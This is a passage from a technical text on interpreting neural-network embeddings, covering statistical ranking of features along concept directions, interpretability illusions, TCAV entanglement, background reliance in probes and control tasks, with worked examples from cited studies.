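Images have no ready-made features to use as heatmap rows, so Chen picks ten random images from each bin and displays them in a column, as he did with the handwritten digits. The same display works for texts or patient records. If the encoder has convolutional filters, an analyst can show one filter's response to each image instead of the image itself.

Ten random images are enough to show what is common in a bin but not what is rare. If 10% of a bin's images are of one kind, a sample of ten misses all of them 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The sample also gives only a rough estimate of how common a property is. If seven of the ten images have it, the 95% confidence interval for its share of the bin runs from about 35% to 93%. Drawing a second set of ten is an easy way to see which impressions depend on the particular sample.

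### Ranking features by chi-squared test

With hundreds of features, a complete heatmap would be unreadable. Chen therefore ranks features by how strongly the data contradict the hypothesis that the feature and the projection value are independent. He uses Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the number of patients O observed in each cell with the number E expected under independence:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

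For example, suppose that 30% of all patients have cancer and a bin contains 200 patients. The expected number with cancer is 60. If 90 of the 200 have cancer, that cell adds (90 − 60)²/60 = 15 to the total.

The p-value is the probability of a total at least this large if the feature and the projection value were independent. It depends on the degrees of freedom, which are (number of feature values − 1) × (number of bins − 1), or 6 for a two-valued feature over seven bins. For cluster 1, cancer ranks first, with p = 2.86 × 10⁻²²⁵, and age second, with p = 1.04 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

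A small p-value doesn't necessarily mean a strong association. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which sets out the position of the American Statistical Association, warn that even a tiny effect produces a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Cramér's V is one measure of strength that does not automatically grow with the sample. It runs from 0 (no association) to 1 and is defined as

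V = √(χ² / (n × m)),

where n is the number of patients and m is the smaller of (feature values − 1) and (bins − 1). If half the patients have a feature, V is 0.1 when the feature's share is 45% in the bins of the lower half of the ranking and 55% in those of the upper half. The p-value for this weak association depends almost entirely on the number of patients:

| Patients | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
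| 200 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.003 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

Chen's p-values are enough to work out approximate values of V for cluster 1, assuming that the tests used all seven bins and divided age into quarters:

| Feature | p-value | Approximate V |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer (none, non-metastatic, metastatic) | 2.86 × 10⁻²²⁵ | 0.52 |
| Age | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.21 |
| Diabetes | 2.46 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.20 |
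| Dementia | 4.15 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.17 |
| Female | 1.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.14 |

Cancer stands out by either measure. Among the two-valued features, the p-value for diabetes is about 40 million times smaller than the one for sex, although the associations differ only modestly in strength. V is easiest to compare between features with the same number of values. It is also biased upwards. With 2,000 patients and seven bins, even an unrelated two-valued feature would have a V of about 0.05.

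A significance threshold would barely narrow the list. Thirteen of the 14 features have p-values below 0.001 for cluster 1, and the other, serum sodium, has a p-value of 0.06. Chen suggests a method by Benjamini and Yekutieli for choosing a threshold when many tests share the same projection values. It limits the expected share of false findings among the features that pass. With a limit of 5%, the same 13 features pass.

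This is unsurprising because the network receives all 14 features as inputs, and it would be a coincidence if any of them had exactly no relation to the projection value. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, cites Jacob Cohen's remark that a null hypothesis, taken literally, is always false. With a large sample, an analyst learns more from the size of an association than from whether it exists.

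The ranking also omits the direction of each association. Cancer ranks first for clusters 1, 3 and 4, but high-scoring patients tend to have metastatic cancer in cluster 1 and no cancer in clusters 3 and 4. A high rank doesn't mean that a feature rises or falls steadily with the score, because reordering the bins doesn't change the chi-squared total. For example, age ranks third for cluster 3, but its high-scoring patients are neither especially young nor especially old. Chen suggests testing for a steady trend in a continuous feature with Kendall's tau, which doesn't need bins.

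The test also becomes unreliable when expected counts are small. A common rule is that most cells should have an expected count of at least 5. If 3% of patients have a condition, a bin of 100 patients has an expected count of only 3. Merging neighbouring bins can solve this.

### Features that matter only together

Testing features one at a time can miss a pattern that depends on a combination of them. Suppose young patients with cancer and old patients without it have high projection values, while old patients with cancer and young patients without it have low ones. If the four groups are the same size, half the patients with cancer have high values, and so do half of those without it. The same is true of young and old patients, so testing either feature alone shows no relationship with the projection value, even though the two together determine whether it is high or low.

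Chen looks for such combinations by fitting a regression tree, which predicts the projection value from a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. In his tree for cluster 1, patients without cancer who are younger than 68.44 and have serum creatinine below 2.55 have a predicted value of −0.63. He cautions that the tree may change with the patients used to fit it and with the settings that limit its size. A combination is more convincing if it recurs in trees fitted to different random halves of the patients.

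### Why the top-ranked inputs are not enough

Skipping the bins and looking only at the inputs that score highest can mislead, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They passed 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model, and took one embedding of 768 numbers per sentence from the last layer. They then sorted the sentences of each collection by their dot products with various directions.

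One of these directions was a single coordinate, neuron 221. Its top sentences suggested a different meaning in each of three collections:

| Collection | Examples among the top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Sentences that begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

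To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences had something in common. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, some the top ten for a random direction, and some ten random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was top-ranked or random. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. For each neuron, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

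*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the study gives no confidence intervals. The percentages are imprecise because there are only 25 to 33 sets of each kind, but the gap between random directions and random sentences is too large to be explained by this imprecision.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar embeddings, so the ten furthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood and share a subject. Different collections also occupy different regions of the space. Suppose the direction is (1, 0), one collection has a group of questions about songs at (5, 4), and another has a group of dated events at (5, −4). Each group ranks first in its own collection with a score of 5, but the direction does not separate songs from dates. Some patterns may also have depended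 on who was looking, since some annotators found them far more often than others.

This problem especially affects anchor directions from clusters, because the analyst has to name them by looking at the inputs. The random directions in the BERT study show that a sensible name is weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also examined the whole range of scores. They divided each collection into five equal groups by score and counted how often 915 common words and word fragments appeared in each group. By chance, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five groups for a given neuron only 1.7% of the time. In any one collection, it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It did so in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Most trends along a neuron were therefore specific to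 some of the collections and a few held in all of them, a difference that ten top sentences could not have shown.

### Sampling across the range

Similar evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an embedding as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one input. Researchers often ask a language model to describe each feature from examples that activate it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared descriptions based on the strongest examples with descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths. They tested both kinds of description on examples from each tenth of that range and on texts that did not activate the feature.

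Descriptions based on the strongest examples were more specific and better for ruling out texts that did not activate the feature, but worse for identifying texts that activated it weakly. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations scored better on average but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that the strongest examples can leave out part of what a feature responds to. For one feature, images with lower activation showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. Images with high activation consistently showed a tennis ball, but their surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest images would probably call it a "tennis ball" feature and miss its response to courts.

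One compromise is to show both the strongest examples and examples from across the range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describing model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero range. For a projection plot, an analyst could add the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked inputs to random samples from every bin.

Random sampling adds uncertainty. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored descriptions of about 250 features per experiment on four measures, repeating the scoring with different random examples. On three of the measures, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores varied much less between draws. An analyst who compares many directions and picks the one with the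 clearest display should therefore check that choice on newly drawn inputs before trusting it.

### What a plot can support

Chen writes of his plots that "No causal claims are made." The plots for cluster 1 support some statements but not others that sound similar:

| Statement | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Among the plotted patients, those with higher projection values tended to be older. | Yes | The scatter plot and heatmap show this directly. |
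| The network predicted shorter survival, on average, for patients with high values. | Yes | The survival heatmap averages these predictions. |
| Patients with high values died sooner. | No | The heatmap contains no observed survival times. |
| Most patients with metastatic cancer have high values. | No | The cells give shares of each bin, not of patients with the disease. |
| The direction stands for age. | No | Cancer has a stronger association with it. |
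| The network predicts short survival because these patients are old. | No | This is a causal claim and needs a test that changes the input or the embedding. |
| The same pattern holds at other hospitals. | No | Someone would have to repeat the analysis with their patients. |

The supported statements also depend on the analyst's choices, such as the number of clusters and the bin boundaries. SUPPORT has five directions and 14 features, which makes 70 tests before anyone tries a different number of clusters. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every analysis they ran and how they chose which results to report.

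Chen suggests using the plots to check whether a network's associations agree with the medical literature and to find new ones worth investigating. Agreement is reassuring but weak evidence that the network has learned anything sophisticated. Cancer and old age are associated with shorter survival in the patient records, so even a simple model could reproduce the pattern along cluster 1. An unexpected association can be more informative, provided it also appears in patients whose data were not used to find it.

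## Other properties that enter a concept direction

A concept direction can rank inputs by properties the analyst didn't mean to measure. This is hard to detect with hospital patients because nobody knows exactly how the network should arrange them. Chen's handwritten digits make a better test because he knew exactly how the survival times attached to them were generated.

### Digits arranged by survival

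Each image's survival time comes from a narrow distribution around a mean that depends only on the digit. About half the records are censored: they end before the event, so they show only that the true survival time is longer than the recorded one. The digits differ greatly in how often this happens:

| Digit | Mean survival time | Censored test records |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.75 | 1% |
| 6 | 2.00 | 3% |
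| 1 | 2.25 | 6% |
| 4 | 4.75 | 34% |
| 3 | 5.00 | 35% |
| 2 | 5.25 | 38% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 71% |
| 9 | 10.75 | 97% |
| 7 | 11.00 | 99% |
| 0 | 11.25 | 100% |

Chen trained DeepSurv, a widely used survival network that outputs one risk number per input. It ordered about 95% of comparable pairs of test images correctly. It never received the digit labels, so separating two digits with similar survival records would have done little to reduce its training loss.

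Images with high projections along the anchor direction for a given digit tend to show that digit or one of its neighbours in the table. For example, images of 1s score high along the direction for 4. An axis labelled "digit 4" therefore ranks images partly by survival time.

The mean survival time of digit 5 differs by at least 2.75 from that of every other digit, so a network that arranged images by survival time alone should have separated the 5s from the rest. Instead, many other digits appear in the two highest bins along the digit 5 direction, and all of them have censoring rates above 35%. Chen suspects that censoring is the cause, which is plausible given how DeepSurv is trained. Training compares each image whose event was observed with the images still under observation at that time. A censored image can only appear among the latter, so the network learns that it outlasted some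 other images but not when its event would have occurred.

When Chen used the censored records themselves as a concept set, the resulting direction sorted the digits from the least to the most censored. This is also the order of their survival times, so "long survival" would describe the axis equally well. The two orders match because each censoring time is drawn uniformly at random from a range that runs from the shortest survival time to the 90th percentile. A record's chance of being censored is therefore the share of this range that lies below its survival time. The zeros, which make up about a tenth of the images, all have survival times beyond the end of the range, so 100% of them are censored, as the table shows.

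These data therefore can't show whether digit 5's direction follows censoring or survival time. Drawing new labels with the same censoring rate for every digit would test whether censoring is responsible. If other digits still scored high along digit 5's direction, censoring could not be the main cause.

### Red and triangles

In the digits example, concepts mix because of the property the network was trained to predict. Two visual concepts can also mix because they occur together. *Explaining Explainability* studies this using Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images with four objects each. In the simpler version, each object has one of three colours, one of four shapes and one of three textures. A small network is trained to identify which combinations an image contains, such as "red triangles" or "striped triangles".

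They trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset and estimated several CAVs per concept, using a different random comparison set each time. They then averaged the cosines between the CAVs for every pair of concepts and arranged the averages in a grid, called a similarity matrix. As red and triangles became more closely linked in the images, their directions converged:

| Version | Rule | Cosine between "red" and "triangle" |
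|---|---|---|
| E1 | All combinations are equally common | No positive association |
| E2 | Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| E3 | Only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red | Close to that between two "red" CAVs |

The researchers attribute the trend to the growing association between the concepts. But the example images changed along with the training images, and this alone could make the directions more similar. Each example image for "red" contains four red objects of any shapes that its version allows, and in E2 they are all triangles.

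Suppose an embedding has two perpendicular coordinates, the share of objects that are red and the share that are triangles, and that the nine colour and shape pairs remaining in E2 are equally common. Random images then average (1/9, 3/9), while every "red" example is at (1, 1). The difference of means is (8/9, 6/9), which points along (0.8, 0.6). The "red" direction therefore leans 37 degrees towards "triangle", even though this network represents the two concepts separately. In E1, the same calculation gives (1, 0). In E3, the "red" and "triangle" examples are the same kind of picture, so the two directions must agree whatever the network has learned.

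In this calculation, the E2 directions for "red" and "triangle" would have a cosine of 0.82. The researchers measured a small cosine, perhaps because they trained classifiers instead of subtracting means. Someone could find out how much the training images contribute by estimating directions in all three networks from the same E1 examples.

Similarity matrices for ordinary photographs can also expose problems in the examples. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the directions most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge pictures were taken beside a path or road.

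The matrices for Elements also contain negative cosines between concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue. The researchers think training favours opposed representations for such concepts. A simpler explanation is that the direction for red comes from comparing red images with random ones, some of which are blue. If each of three colours has its own perpendicular coordinate, random images average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference of means is then (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) for red and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) for blue, and their cosine is −0.5. With k colours the cosine is −1/(k − 1), or −0.2 for six. This fits the weaker negative cosines the researchers found in a version of Elements with more colours and shapes. Whatever the cause, a low score along "red" can mean that an image contains a lot of blue.

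### A misleading score for red

The mixing in E2 also affected TCAV scores. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape. In E1, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers, but in E2 "red" also had high scores.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the output rises with the share of triangles and ignores colour. Its sensitivity along the "red" direction, (0.8, 0.6), is positive for every image, because moving along that direction increases the share of triangles. "Red" would get the highest possible TCAV score even though colour has no effect on the output.

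The researchers conclude that this is probably what happened. The network correctly classified all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained a striped triangle, so they infer that it is unlikely to use red.

Their evidence rules out a network that requires red, since such a network would have missed green or blue striped triangles. The network could still use red as an extra clue, because every striped red object in E2 is a triangle, so doing this would cause no errors on these images. Testing another 5,000 images from E2 would leave the same gap. Striped red squares, which E2 never contains, would be a much better test.

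### Comparing rankings as well as directions

A cosine compares two directions, but an analyst usually wants to know whether they produce similar rankings. If the embeddings have the covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the scores along directions u and v is

u · Σv / √((u · Σu)(v · Σv)).

If two coordinates have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the scores along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) also have a correlation of 0.8. A cosine similarity matrix would not show this connection, because the cosine between the two directions is 0.

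*Explaining Explainability* therefore checks more directly, by comparing how pictures of triangles and random pictures score along the "red" direction. Both scored about the same in E1, but the triangles scored higher in E2 and E3. An analyst can extend this check to every pair of concepts by ranking labelled examples of one along the direction for the other and putting the AUCs in a grid. Off-diagonal values far from 0.5 suggest entanglement, provided that the labelled examples of each concept contain the other about as often as usual.

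### Directions that encode a place

A concept direction can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. When researchers flatten an image network's grid of features into one long embedding, the direction has a separate set of weights for each position.

Suppose a layer has one stripe detector for the left half of a picture and one for the right. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the direction is (1, 0). A new picture with stripes on the right has the embedding (0, 2) and scores 0, the same as a picture without stripes.

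To find this kind of dependence, *Explaining Explainability* maps the length of the direction's weights at each position:

S(h, w) = √(Σ v(c, h, w)²),

where h and w give the row and column and the sum runs over the layer's channels c. The researchers prefer this length to the average weight because large positive and negative weights can cancel in an average.

Some concept sets from the Elements dataset had objects on only one side of the picture. Others used photographs with either the middle or the edges greyed out. The weights in the resulting directions matched the concept's position in these examples and were near zero wherever it never appeared. Pictures with stripes on the left also scored differently along these directions from pictures with stripes on the right.

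When the concept could appear anywhere in the image, the average map over 30 CAVs was even, but the individual CAVs' maps had uneven patterns that changed with the random comparison images. An analyst who uses a single CAV should therefore look at that CAV's own map.

Directions that combine a concept with a position can be useful if the analyst makes them deliberately. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, TCAV scores were high for "striped left" and "triangle left", but scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from those of random directions. This is evidence that the network responds to a concept differently depending on its position. In a preliminary test, a vision transformer showed a similar but smaller difference.

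### Why a mixed direction can pass a held-out test

Testing on held-out inputs doesn't reveal these problems if the other property also accompanies the concept in those inputs. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for "horse" and one for "grass". Each property raises its own coordinate by 2, and both coordinates have noise with variance 1. Grass appears in seven of every eight pictures with horses and one of every eight without.

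The groups' means differ by 2 on the horse coordinate and by 2 × (7/8 − 1/8) = 1.5 on the grass coordinate. The difference of means is (2, 1.5), which points along (0.8, 0.6). A direction that measures only horses would be (1, 0). Their AUCs on new pictures are:

| Comparison | AUC along (0.8, 0.6) | AUC along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures with horses against all without | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Horses on grass against no horse and no grass | 0.98 | 0.92 |
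| Horses without grass against grass without horses | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The mixed direction has the higher overall AUC, so an analyst who looked only at the first row would choose it. But it barely works in the last row, where the usual pairing of horses and grass is reversed. Researchers call such inputs a hard group. They have very little effect on the overall AUC because they are rare in the ordinary test set, where only one in 64 comparisons is between a horse without grass and grass without a horse.

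Testing a hard group usually requires collecting extra pictures. A test set with 100 pictures of horses would include only about 12 without grass. With 12 pictures in each of the two groups being compared, the AUC of a useless direction has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so an AUC of 0.61 can't be distinguished from chance.

### Unneeded properties in a classifier

The direction in this example includes grass, which is unsurprising because grass improves the overall AUC. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier can use another property even when the concept's own coordinates separate the training examples perfectly.

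Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose the first coordinate measures the concept and the second measures something else. Two examples with the concept are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two without it are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. Tilting the direction by 45 degrees raises the margin to about 1.41, so the classifier gives both coordinates equal weight. The second coordinate agrees with the concept in only half the examples, but it gets this weight because those include the two nearest the original boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

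A new input at (1, −2) that has the concept then lands on the wrong side. The proof assumes that the embedding keeps the concept and the other property in separate coordinates, which should make the other property easy to ignore.

Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on language models. In one, the model classified whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never" and "nobody". They varied κ, the share of examples in which the contradiction label matched the negation label. They then trained the model to hide the concept from a classifier that was learning to detect it.

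If this had removed all information about negation, the classifier's accuracy should have dropped to 50%. Instead, it levelled off at a value that rose with κ. The model still had to detect contradictions, and guessing the negation label from the contradiction label is correct with probability κ. At κ = 0.8, for example, a classifier could reach 80% accuracy from an embedding that contained nothing about negation. An embedding that still contained some negation information could give the same figure, so the accuracy does not show whether that information was removed.

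Kumar and colleagues propose a "spuriousness score" to measure the problem. They measure a classifier's accuracy a on the examples where the two labels disagree. They then train another classifier on examples that all have the same value of the other label, so that it cannot learn the correlation, and measure its accuracy a* on the same examples as a. The score is |1 − a/a*|, which is 0.25 when a is 60% and a* is 80%.

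### How much photograph classifiers rely on backgrounds

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined the same problem in ordinary photographs. They estimated directions for 148 kinds of object in one layer of ResNet50. For each object they trained a classifier on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. They then tried to train a second classifier for the same object without showing it any examples:

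1. Run the first classifier on other pictures that lack the object.
2. Collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a new classifier to separate these 50 from ordinary pictures without the object.
4. Test it on the original task of detecting the object.

The second classifier was right 74% of the time, and the first 81%. The average cosine between their directions was 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the first classifier's accuracy comes from properties that merely accompany the object.

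The second classifier's high accuracy shows that an analyst cannot judge a direction by accuracy alone. It is weaker evidence about backgrounds, because the second classifier was trained on pictures selected using the first. Even a perfect "horse" direction would wrongly accept some pictures, perhaps of brown dogs, and a classifier trained on them would learn part of the same direction. The two classifiers also shared their comparison pictures, which raises the cosine between their directions even when neither captures a real concept. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would show how high the cosine gets for these reasons alone.

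Their test with changed backgrounds is more direct. They cut each object out of its test picture and placed it on a random picture without that object. They call the accuracy on these pictures "hard accuracy". A classifier that recognised only the object should do about as well as before, but the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%. Chance is 50%.

Some of the drop may have other causes. Pasted pictures look unnatural, and a new background can push scores past a fixed threshold without changing their order. The AUC on the same pictures would show whether the directions still ranked them well.

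### Which estimators include less background

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared classifiers and the difference of means with several other estimators, including a direction fitted to the outline of the object. For each position in the image grid, they multiplied the embedding's values by the direction's weights and added the results, training the weights so that these sums were high inside the object and low outside it. A "mixed" direction averages this one with the classifier's. They also tested versions that pool the embedding over all positions, so that a feature has the same weight everywhere.

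The same sums measure alignment. With the classifier's constant term b spread evenly over the grid, they add up to its total score, so they show how much each part of the picture contributes. The object share in the table is the fraction of positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline. The last column gives the average cosine between directions for different objects.

| Estimator | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Object share | Cosine between objects |
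|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.086 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.073 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.362 |
| Outline | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.336 |
| Outline, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.055 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| Mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.055 |

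Pooling made every estimator more accurate, both on ordinary pictures and on pictures with new backgrounds. It also made the directions less dependent on position. For "building", the classifier often relied on the upper corners of a picture, perhaps to detect sky, and pooling reduced this. The outline method was the most accurate on new backgrounds but much less accurate on ordinary pictures. The pooled mixed direction matched the best accuracy on ordinary pictures and came third on new backgrounds, just behind the two versions of the outline method, so it is a reasonable choice when outlines are available.

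None of the estimators did well on new backgrounds. The object shares of 0.16 and 0.23 are hard to judge without knowing how much of the picture the object covers on average, because a direction that spread its positive contributions evenly over the picture would have an object share equal to that average.

The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy, whether pooled or not. Pahde and colleagues had found that it best matched a concept's true effect, but in images where nothing else changed with the concept. Adding examples doesn't remove the background's influence. In the horse example, the difference of means stays near (2, 1.5) however many pictures the analyst adds. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 250 per side, classifiers became more accurate but the difference of means did not. A classifier can learn from a few pictures of horses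 on beaches that grass is unnecessary, but those pictures have little effect on an average.

Another of their measures tests how far a direction responds to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the picture or replacing its background. If a change moves the embedding by Δ, the robustness of a direction v of length 1 is

1 − average of |v · Δ| / ‖Δ‖.

With new backgrounds, the unpooled classifier scored 0.938 for robustness, the difference of means 0.908 and the outline method 0.990. A random direction in a layer with about 100,000 coordinates would score higher than all three, at about 0.997. A direction can be robust simply because it responds to almost nothing, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

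### Three sources of mixing

The experiments involve three different sources of mixing, which call for different remedies.

Some other properties enter a concept direction through the examples, as grass did with the horses. Balancing the sets removes this kind of mixing. When half the pictures in each set contain grass, the difference of means becomes (2, 0). Balancing works only for properties the analyst has thought of and can label. Spatial maps and hard groups help find others.

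The network's training data can also mix other properties into a concept direction. Chen's network learned to arrange digits by their survival records, so a direction estimated from correctly labelled 7s still ranks 9s highly. If the encoder has discarded the distinction between two properties, better examples cannot restore it, but the analyst can look for it in an earlier layer or retrain the network on data in which the properties vary separately.

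The third source is overlap between directions in the embedding. In a layer with more features than neurons, the directions for two concepts can overlap even if the concepts are unrelated in the examples and the training data. Suppose "horse" moves embeddings along (1, 0) and "boat" moves them along (0.6, 0.8). With balanced examples, the difference of means for "horse" is (1, 0), but adding a boat to a picture still raises its horse score.

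The analyst can correct this by subtracting the part of the horse direction that lies along "boat":

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

Along the direction (0.8, −0.6), boats score 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 and horses still score 0.8. With many concepts, it is easier to estimate the directions together by regression, as Zhou and Gerych did.

| Source of mixing | Sign of it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
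| Examples | Falls when the analyst balances the sets | Balanced examples, or pooling if position is the problem |
| Training data | Remains with balanced examples but is absent in a network trained on other data | Another layer or new training |
| Overlap in the embedding | Remains with balanced examples, although the concepts were unrelated in training | Directions estimated together |

A similarity matrix can reflect all three sources, so it cannot identify the cause on its own. Recomputing the matrix with balanced examples shows how much of the similarity came from the examples. Hard groups show that a direction relies on another property, but not why.

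Subtraction is riskier when the analyst doesn't know the second direction exactly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a classifier on wrongly accepted pictures and subtracted its direction from the original concept direction. For "car", images generated to match the corrected direction showed much less road and vegetation. But if the subtracted direction contains some of the concept itself, subtraction removes that part too.

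Kumar and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly trains a classifier for an unwanted concept and removes its direction from the embeddings. They applied it to models that did not use the concept, so removing it should not have affected accuracy. But on the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every correlation they tested above κ = 0.5, the value at which the concept and main-task labels are unrelated. The classifiers had also learned features that the models needed for their main task, so the method removed those too.

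### When two concepts cannot be separated

Correcting for overlap costs accuracy, because it discards the part of the signal that the two concepts share. Suppose each concept shifts embeddings by 2, the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the shifts have a cosine of r. Along a direction that ignores the second concept, the first one shifts scores by only 2√(1 − r²):

| Cosine between the shifts | AUC for the first concept after correction |
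|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

When two concept directions have a cosine of 1 or −1, any direction orthogonal to one is also orthogonal to the other. More examples or a better estimator can't separate the two concepts, but they might be separable at another layer.

No calculation can separate two concepts that always occur together in the examples, as red and triangles do in E3, because the analyst has the same pictures for both. New inputs with only one of the two properties can solve this, if someone can make them. A network trained on E3 will compute embeddings for green triangles and red squares even though its training data contained neither. With medical records, such inputs may not exist, and an axis then needs a label that names both properties, such as "older patients with cancer".

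## What a clear or flat projection shows about what the network encodes

If inputs with a concept rank well above the others, even on held-out inputs and with balanced examples, the concept is linearly decodable. Researchers often conclude that the network has learned the concept, but a concept can be linearly decodable without any training. They also take a flat ranking as a sign that the network hasn't learned the concept, though it shows only that one direction failed to separate the inputs. *α-TCAV*, for example, treats the accuracy of a CAV as the answer to whether the network encodes the concept.

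### Concepts inherited from the input

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, trained a network to predict whether men with prostate cancer would die of it. Its inputs included two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope. Doctors combine these scores into a grade from 1 to 5. The network never received the grade, but classifiers trained on its last hidden layer recognised each grade in held-out patients with 90% to 100% accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had implicitly learned the grading system.

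However, patients have grade 5 whenever their two scores add up to 9 or more, so the sum of these inputs ranks them perfectly before the network has computed anything. A classifier could recover this grade from any layer that preserves the scores.

Layers with random weights preserve a lot of information too. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and a concept shifts their mean by a distance of 4. The best direction in the input has an AUC of Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998. An untrained layer that computes 1,000 random weighted sums of the coordinates almost surely loses nothing, because the sums determine the original values. With only 250 sums, about a quarter of the squared distance remains, so the groups are about 2 noise standard deviations apart and the best direction still has an AUC of about 0.92.

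Chen's hospital data has the same problem, since "has cancer" and "female" are among the network's 14 inputs. His results on handwritten digits are better evidence of learning. An untrained network might well separate zeros from ones, because they look different. But we wouldn't expect it to put zeros next to sevens and nines, because the three digits have little in common except their long survival times.

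### Control tasks

A classifier can also succeed by learning the concept from the labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained classifiers on embeddings from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A classifier can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label.

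Unlike shuffled labels, these labels stay the same each time a word appears, so a classifier that has memorised each word's label also does well on new sentences that contain the same words.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Classifier | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
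| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 on the control task. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, didn't help and left selectivity at 4.1.

An analyst can adapt this check to pictures. To test a direction for "animal", the analyst gives each kind of object a random label, so that dogs and cups might form one group and horses and chairs the other, then estimates a direction for this grouping and ranks new pictures of the same objects along it. If this direction separates its two groups almost as well as the "animal" direction separates animals from other objects, the embedding may only distinguish kinds of object. Random groupings can easily do this well in a wide layer, where a linear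 classifier can separate arbitrary groups.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that embeddings contain no information about control tasks. Its own method for detecting parts of speech scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. It therefore looked like the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments suggested the opposite. Control labels are assigned to words at random, but an embedding can still identify the word, so a method that reads word identity well will do well on the control task. Low selectivity can therefore reflect what is in the embedding as well as how flexible the classifier is.

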